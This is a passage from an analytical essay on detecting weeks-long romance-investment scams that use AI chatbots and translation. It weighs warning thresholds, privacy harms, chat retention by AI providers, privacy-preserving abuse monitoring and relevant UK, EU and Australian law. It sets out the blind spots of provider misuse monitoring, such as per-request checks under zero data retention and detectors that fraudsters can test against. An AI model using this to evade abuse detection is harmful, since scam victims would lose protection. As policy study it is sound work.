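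A platform could measure both effects with a randomised trial. It could warn some users at the first weak sign and others only after stronger evidence, then compare how many in each group blocked the sender, sent money or ignored a later warning. It would also have to follow up the false alarms to find out how many honest friendships the warnings ended.

### Missed campaigns and the choice of threshold

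A company that avoids false accusations by rarely acting will leave more victims unprotected. Martin lost about $69,000, far more than most people would lose from a day without a messaging app. Platforms seem to act too rarely. GASA's *Appeals Centre Europe Report Points to Gaps in Social Media Scam Moderation* reports that Appeals Centre Europe overturned 36 of 45 decisions to leave possible scam content online. The sample is small and includes only decisions that someone disputed.

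Dating companies face similar complaints. In a letter to Match Group, which owns Tinder, US senators Hassan and Blackburn cite a 2023 survey in which users were more than three times as likely to rate dating companies "very bad" as "very good" at removing fake accounts. Match Group removed or suspended 660,000 accounts in a year, more than 610,000 of them for scams and spam, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Reports 660,000 Suspended Accounts in Past Year*. That total can't show whether the company is too strict or too lenient without figures for missed fakes and wrongful bans.

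The right threshold depends on two quantities. Let *B* be the loss that a response prevents if the campaign is real, and *C* the harm it does if the person is innocent. Acting does more good than harm on average when the probability of a campaign is greater than:

*C* / (*B* + *C*)

The amounts in this example are invented. Suppose a campaign conversation costs its target $6,000 on average, with most targets losing nothing and a few losing their savings. A warning prevents a quarter of that loss, a verification block prevents half, a ban prevents three-quarters, and a police report prevents all of it.

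| Response | Loss prevented (*B*) | Harm to an innocent person (*C*) | Minimum probability of a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | $1,500 | $5 | 0.33% |
| Verification block | $3,000 | $50 | 1.6% |
| Ban | $4,500 | $1,000 | 18% |
| Police report | $6,000 | $20,000 | 77% |

With these amounts, a flag that is right 3.5% of the time justifies a warning or a verification block, but not a ban. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, flags are right 0.36% of the time, and only a warning is still worthwhile, barely. When flags are right 3.5% of the time, the company would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6 to justify a ban and about 91 to justify a police report.

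The case for warnings is less certain than it appears in the table. If one false warning in 50 ended an honest relationship worth $10,000 to the person, the average harm would be at least $200, and the minimum probability needed to justify a warning would rise to 12%. Warning fatigue could also raise the minimum. If people ignored so many warnings that each prevented only $120 in losses, the minimum would be 4%, just above the detector's precision. Even warnings, the mildest response, therefore need evidence that they work and that false ones do little harm.

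The company chooses the threshold but bears only part of the harm from either kind of error. If it misses Lin, Martin loses his savings, and if it wrongly accuses an innocent user, that user loses the account. The company mostly pays for reviewers, complaints and lost customers, so the threshold that suits its budget may be quite different from the one that does the least harm.

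## Privacy costs and the law on monitoring

A false accusation harms the person a detector flags. Monitoring also reduces everyone else's privacy, because a company has to read many innocent conversations to find a few campaigns. How much privacy people lose depends on what the company reads, how long it keeps the text, and whether it links the text to a person. European law limits all three, while newer laws in several countries push platforms and banks to do more against fraud.

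### What each level must read, store and link

A message filter can delete each message as soon as it has finished checking it. A conversation detector has to store some information about the exchange for as long as the relationship lasts, which was eight weeks for Martin. An account detector needs weeks of records from many exchanges, all linked to one identity.

| Level | Must read | Must store | Must link |
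|---|---|---|---|
| Message | One message, or one prompt and its reply | Nothing after the verdict | Nothing |
| Conversation | Both sides of one exchange | The text, a summary or a score, until the relationship ends | Each message to its exchange |
| Account | Text, or only contacts and times, across all exchanges | Weeks of records | Exchanges to an account, and accounts to a shared device, card or address |

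Monitoring at a higher level isn't always more intrusive. A messaging platform can count how many strangers Lin's account writes to without opening any messages, whereas a conversation detector has to read the messages about Martin's late wife. But to count them, the platform needs a record of who contacts whom, which can reveal an affair or a visit to a lawyer even if nobody reads the messages.

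Monitoring by a model provider also affects people who never used the model. Martin has no agreement with the company behind the translation app, yet the worker enters his messages into the app every day. He can't ask the company to delete them because he doesn't know it has them. An honest woman abroad is in the same position if her partner uses a chatbot to translate her letters.

### Four privacy harms

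The most immediate harm is that employees or contractors may read private messages. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), for instance, tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has yet tested that claim. Some loss of privacy is hard to avoid when investigating a courtship suspected of being fake, because someone has to read the private messages to judge whether they are sincere.

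Stored text can also be exposed through a breach or a court order. In February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight victims and injured 27 people (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). Victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 3 December, a federal judge refused to keep the teenage attacker's ChatGPT conversations sealed and ordered their release on 8 December (Faisal, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, 2026). The judge allowed redactions only for weapons advice and some identifying details. OpenAI's argument based on the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, failed.

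That ruling concerns one attacker whose chats the press had already widely reported, so it offers little guidance on ordinary users. The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI affected far more people. In 2025, the court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within a month, except when it needs them for legal or security reasons. The order showed how broad that exception can be, though a company can't be forced to hand over text it never stored.

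A third harm is the reuse of data for another purpose. In a privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). If courts agree, users' protection will depend heavily on terms that few users read. Fraud detection would also create a new kind of sensitive record, a list of people flagged as lonely, trusting and about to invest. Such a list would be valuable to advertisers and even more valuable to scam compounds.

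Finally, people may censor themselves. If Martin thought a company was reading his messages, he might not mention his grief or ask a chatbot whether Lin is genuine. This harm is the hardest to measure because unsent messages leave no record. It also depends on what people believe about monitoring, so a more private design reduces it only if they trust the design.

An automatic message filter that stores nothing largely avoids the first three harms but can still cause self-censorship. Conversation-level and account-level monitoring can cause all four.

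### How long the main providers keep chats

The consumer rules in the table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice. The rules for developers come from OpenAI's guide to its developer interface, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

| Service | Ordinary text | Main exceptions |
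|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats up to 30 days; longer for security or legal reasons |
| Claude, consumer | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years and their safety scores up to 7; up to 5 years, without names, if the user allows training |
| Gemini, consumer | 18 months, unless the user picks another period | 72 hours for temporary chats or with activity saving off; up to 3 years if a human reviewed the chat |
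| OpenAI, developers | Up to 30 days | No prompts or replies kept under zero data retention |
| Claude, developers | Up to 30 days | Zero data retention for most models; flagged chats up to 2 years and their scores up to 7 |
| Gemini, developers | 55 days | – |

Zero data retention means that the provider doesn't store prompts and replies after it has answered. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it to approved business customers. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law requires it to report, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged sessions for up to two years.

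Since June 2026, Anthropic has also required 30-day retention for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos families, because some attacks become visible only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Business customers objected, and Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use. Anthropic then exempted eligible customers while it built a system that stores the data with the customer. The headline overstates this change, because Anthropic's rules still require 30-day retention for these models, including the new Fable 5.2, unless the company authorises otherwise.

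OpenAI can likewise withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read content its classifiers flag. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, so a fraudulent customer would have time to leave.

### What each rule makes undetectable

Martin's campaign lasts longer than a 30-day log covers. On the first day of week six, when Lin starts guiding the deposits, the log goes back only to day 6, so it no longer includes the wrong-number text or the move to another app. Google's 55-day retention period would cover nearly all eight weeks, but the victims Oak and Shafiq interviewed described friendships of 3 to 11 months before the investment came up.

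Consumer accounts can preserve a much longer history, but fraudsters control most of the settings. ChatGPT may hold a year of romance scam chats if the fraudster never deletes them, while Gemini may hold only three days of chats if activity saving is turned off. Google says it keeps some data longer to prevent fraud and abuse.

When a customer has a zero data retention agreement, the provider can't compare today's request with yesterday's. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. If Lin's translation app had such an agreement, the provider would see thousands of unconnected sentences. An automated persona would still be visible, because each of its requests includes the earlier conversation. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for their users' compliance, which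 leaves deployers, such as the small firm behind the app, to search for slow campaigns.

Keeping flagged chats longer helps only if something triggers a flag. The moderation tools that Gressel and colleagues tested did not correctly flag any of the romance-baiting dialogues, so a two-year rule would probably preserve the pitch but not the month of friendly messages before it. Safety scores kept for seven years could still help a provider recognise a returning fraudster.

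Scammers also seem to make little use of the Fable and Mythos models that Anthropic's mandatory retention covers. Anthropic found these models used in only one of the misuse cases it published in September 2026, which involved copying a model's abilities. The operators in the other cases, including those behind the fake dating apps, used cheaper or older model families, for which approved customers can still get zero data retention.

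These limits matter little for the strongest account-level signal, which is that the worker courts twenty people at once. A provider that can group his requests could notice this within a day or two.

### Designs that keep less

On-device detection keeps the text away from companies but can't use signals from other conversations, such as those involving Lin's nineteen other targets. The company also can't count the detector's mistakes unless users choose to report them, and fraudsters can install the same software and rewrite their messages until it no longer flags them.

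A company could instead delete the text and keep a running score, since the CUSUM rule needs only one number per conversation. For a service with a million conversations of six messages a day each, this would mean storing a million scores and the codes that identify the conversations, rather than the 360 million messages sent over 60 days. Someone who stole this data could learn whose conversations had suspicious scores but couldn't read the messages.

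The drawback of storing only a score is that nobody can check it. A reviewer couldn't see why a conversation reached the threshold, an innocent user would have nothing specific to rebut, and the company couldn't apply a better detector to old messages. A written summary keeps the reasons, but it also concentrates the most sensitive facts in a few lines, such as that Martin is widowed and has retirement savings. Both approaches keep some data, and the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time without doing so.

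Aggregate clustering protects privacy by discarding groups of conversations below a minimum size, which could include Lin's twenty chats. Lowering that minimum makes smaller campaigns visible, but it also exposes small groups of innocent people.

Staff see fewer private conversations if they review only those that have been flagged. For the data that Anthropic keeps under its 30-day rule, staff can't read conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. But reviewers then rarely see what the automated system missed. To estimate recall, a company would have to let people read a random sample of unflagged chats, nearly all of them innocent.

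The newest designs leave the text with the business customer. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, works roughly as follows:

1. The customer stores the prompts and replies on its own systems. In a variant, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated software examines related interactions together.
3. If it finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity.
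4. OpenAI decides whether to act. A customer that disagrees can choose to share the text in an appeal.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an equivalent that sends flags directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. This suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password. It would also help the maker of an honest translation app, who can tell the app's users apart.

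Warning the customer would fail if the customer were the fraudster. A studio like the one behind the fake dating apps would receive the warning about its own campaign. OpenAI would at least get a category label in that case, but its staff couldn't read the text to check it, and a label alone is weak evidence for a ban. Neither company explains how it would detect a single campaign spread across several customers' accounts. Neither design covers everyone. OpenAI's is for eligible business customers and excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

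Technical guarantees could make such promises easier to verify. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who works on this at OpenAI, describes combining encryption with confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a chip that the machine's operator can't read. Remote attestation lets an outsider confirm which software is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Appeals are especially difficult in cases of suspected romance fraud, because the evidence is the private conversation.

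### Encrypted messages and scanning on the phone

On an end-to-end encrypted service, the platform can't read messages unless a user reports them, so it has to judge accounts by their behaviour. It might notice that Lin's account writes to many strangers and is rarely contacted first. That may be enough to catch a worker courting twenty people from one account, but it is little help in catching one who spreads his targets over twenty accounts.

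Scanning on users' devices would restore access to the content, but people disagree sharply about it. In the best-known dispute, Apple announced in 2021 that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading the photos to its cloud storage. It dropped the plan the following year, after security researchers and privacy groups protested.

Supporters of such scanning argue that without it, encryption hides serious crimes from anyone who might stop them. They point out that the phone already handles the readable text and could reveal only the few items that match, leaving everyone else's messages private. Opponents reply that a conversation is no longer confidential if software can report it before encrypting it. Governments could later require the same software to search for political material, and attackers could exploit it. Every false match would also expose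 an innocent person.

Software that scans for fraud has no list of known files to compare against, so it has to judge weeks of conversation and makes far more errors than file matching does. If the detector that Adnan and colleagues built reported automatically, it would send a company about 27,000 of every million innocent conversations. But the intended victim is part of the conversation and has a reason to want the scan, so the scan can be voluntary and show its result only to that person.

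A warning that stays on Martin's phone avoids most of the opponents' objections, unlike automatic reporting to the platform or the police. But once the local scanner is on hundreds of millions of phones, an update could change where its results go, so users need a way to check what the software sends.

### Duties to act against fraud

Laws against online fraud mostly target the companies that carry messages or money. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 makes fraud a priority offence. Social media, dating and messaging services must assess the risk of fraud, take proportionate steps against it, and promptly remove illegal content once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

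The Act is a poor fit for slow campaigns. It exempts ordinary text messages and email, so it would not cover Lin's first contact. A platform has to treat the later messages as illegal only if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including dishonest intent. A month of talk about breakfast and a bad knee doesn't provide those grounds. Ofcom also can't use its codes to recommend that services run automated detection on private messages or the data about them. Its separate power to require scanning of private messages covers child sexual abuse but not fraud.

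A chatbot comes under the Act if it lets users share content with each other or if it searches the web. A conversation between one person and a model, without either feature, may fall outside the Act. In February 2026, the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, is closer to a duty to detect. Once an industry is formally designated, its companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. The government chose banks, telecoms companies and certain digital platforms, including direct messaging services, as the first industries, but not model providers.

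The Australian law also legally protects a company that restricts an account in good faith while it investigates, for up to 28 days, provided that the restriction is proportionate and is promptly lifted if the company finds no scam. This would let a platform restrict Lin's account in week six without first proving fraud, but it might also make platforms quicker to suspend innocent people.

EU payment law refunds victims mainly for payments they didn't authorise, which doesn't help someone like Martin, who makes the transfer himself. In November 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on a reform that would require banks to refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank. Platforms that had been notified of fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate banks. The new refund would probably not cover romance-baiting, because a fake girlfriend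 who recommends an investment isn't posing as a bank.

The EU's AI Act binds companies that build AI systems. It prohibits certain manipulative systems that cause significant harm, and it requires chatbots to be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI. But when a fraudster builds a scam persona on someone else's model, the disclosure duty falls mainly on the fraudster. Neither rule requires a model provider to examine weeks of conversation for fraud.

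### Limits on monitoring

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both model providers and platforms. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, may collect only what its purpose requires, and may keep it no longer than necessary, though the law sets no fixed time limit. Fraud prevention can qualify as a "legitimate interest", the legal basis Google cites for using Gemini chats to detect fraud and abuse. A company relying on this basis must still weigh its interest against users' rights.

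Monitoring is harder to justify in romantic conversations, because people tell a new partner about their health, religion and sex life. The GDPR gives such information extra protection, and a legitimate interest alone isn't enough to process it. The law also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, which could include closing an account that someone needs for work.

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally bars anyone other than the users from storing or monitoring their communications without consent. Since late 2020 it has covered internet messengers as well as phone companies. It also restricts the use of traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when, so behavioural detection on an encrypted service isn't exempt. A temporary exception passed in 2021 let messaging services look for child sexual abuse, but not for fraud. The directive requires the consent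 of "the users concerned", which leaves it unclear whether Martin alone could consent to a scan of Lin's messages.

This directive probably doesn't protect conversations with a chatbot in the same way, because it concerns communication between people. A model provider may therefore have more freedom to read a worker's prompts than WhatsApp has to read the messages that result from them.

The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits governments from imposing a general duty to monitor on companies that carry or store other people's content. It doesn't stop a platform from looking for fraud voluntarily, and doing so in good faith doesn't by itself remove the platform's protection from liability. Whether the prohibition covers a chatbot depends on the service, because the model writes much of the text.

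| Law | Model provider | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Partly, depending on features | Yes, except for ordinary texts and email |
| Australian scams framework | Not among the first industries | Yes, for designated services |
| EU payment reform | No | Liable if it ignores a notice of fraud |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but no duty to search for fraud | Only for AI systems it builds or uses |
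| GDPR | Yes | Yes |
| ePrivacy confidentiality rules | Probably not for chats with a model | Yes, for private messages |
| Ban on general monitoring duties | Disputed | Yes |

The legal duties to act therefore fall mainly on platforms and banks, although a model provider may be the only company that can read the worker's text. A platform that operates in both Britain and the EU can be fined in Britain for not doing enough about fraud, and in the EU for reading too much of its users' messages.

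### Whether weeks-long fraud justifies weeks-long retention

The argument for long retention is that a company can recognise a slow campaign only from weeks of text, and that protecting people's savings is worth the loss of privacy.

Lin's chat looks innocent on its own until week five, but the whole account looks odd from the first days because it is courting twenty people. A company that can observe many conversations at once can therefore partly make up for a short history by looking across them. Martin's phone can't do this, but it already has the long history.

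Recognising a campaign in week six does not always require the messages from week one. The guided deposit and the demand for tax are strong evidence without them. Earlier messages help mainly by showing a change, such as a friend who never mentioned money and now talks about little else. That could allow an earlier warning, though nobody has measured how much earlier.

Even where the early weeks matter, the company doesn't have to keep the messages from them. It could record the date of first contact, the request to change apps, the first mention of investing and a running score. These items contain much of the evidence that a stage model uses. The availability of this less intrusive method also makes it harder to argue under the GDPR that keeping every message is necessary.

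Stored text is most useful for investigating a campaign after somebody reports it. A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to the Poipet network, and investigators then needed to read what the accounts had written. If Martin reported Lin in week nine, a provider that keeps text for 30 days would already have deleted the first month. But the worker would probably still be courting others, so the recent text might be enough to identify the operation. A company could also start preserving an account's text after the first credible tip or flag, instead of preserving everyone's in case a tip arrives.

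The final step is to compare the money protected with the privacy lost. Take a million conversations, of which 1,000 are campaigns that each cost the target $6,000 on average. Suppose that doubling retention from 30 to 60 days let the company prevent another 10% of those losses, saving $600,000, or 60 cents per conversation. Keeping the extra 180 million messages would be worthwhile only if the average person valued the added risk to their privacy at less than 60 cents. If keeping the running score alone could prevent 8% of the losses, keeping the text as well would save only another 12 cents per conversation.

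These figures are invented. No provider has published real ones comparing how many slow campaigns it finds with 60 days of text and with 30 days of text plus a score kept for longer. Without that comparison, the length of these frauds is a good reason to keep a little information about a conversation for months, but a weak reason to keep everyone's messages that long.
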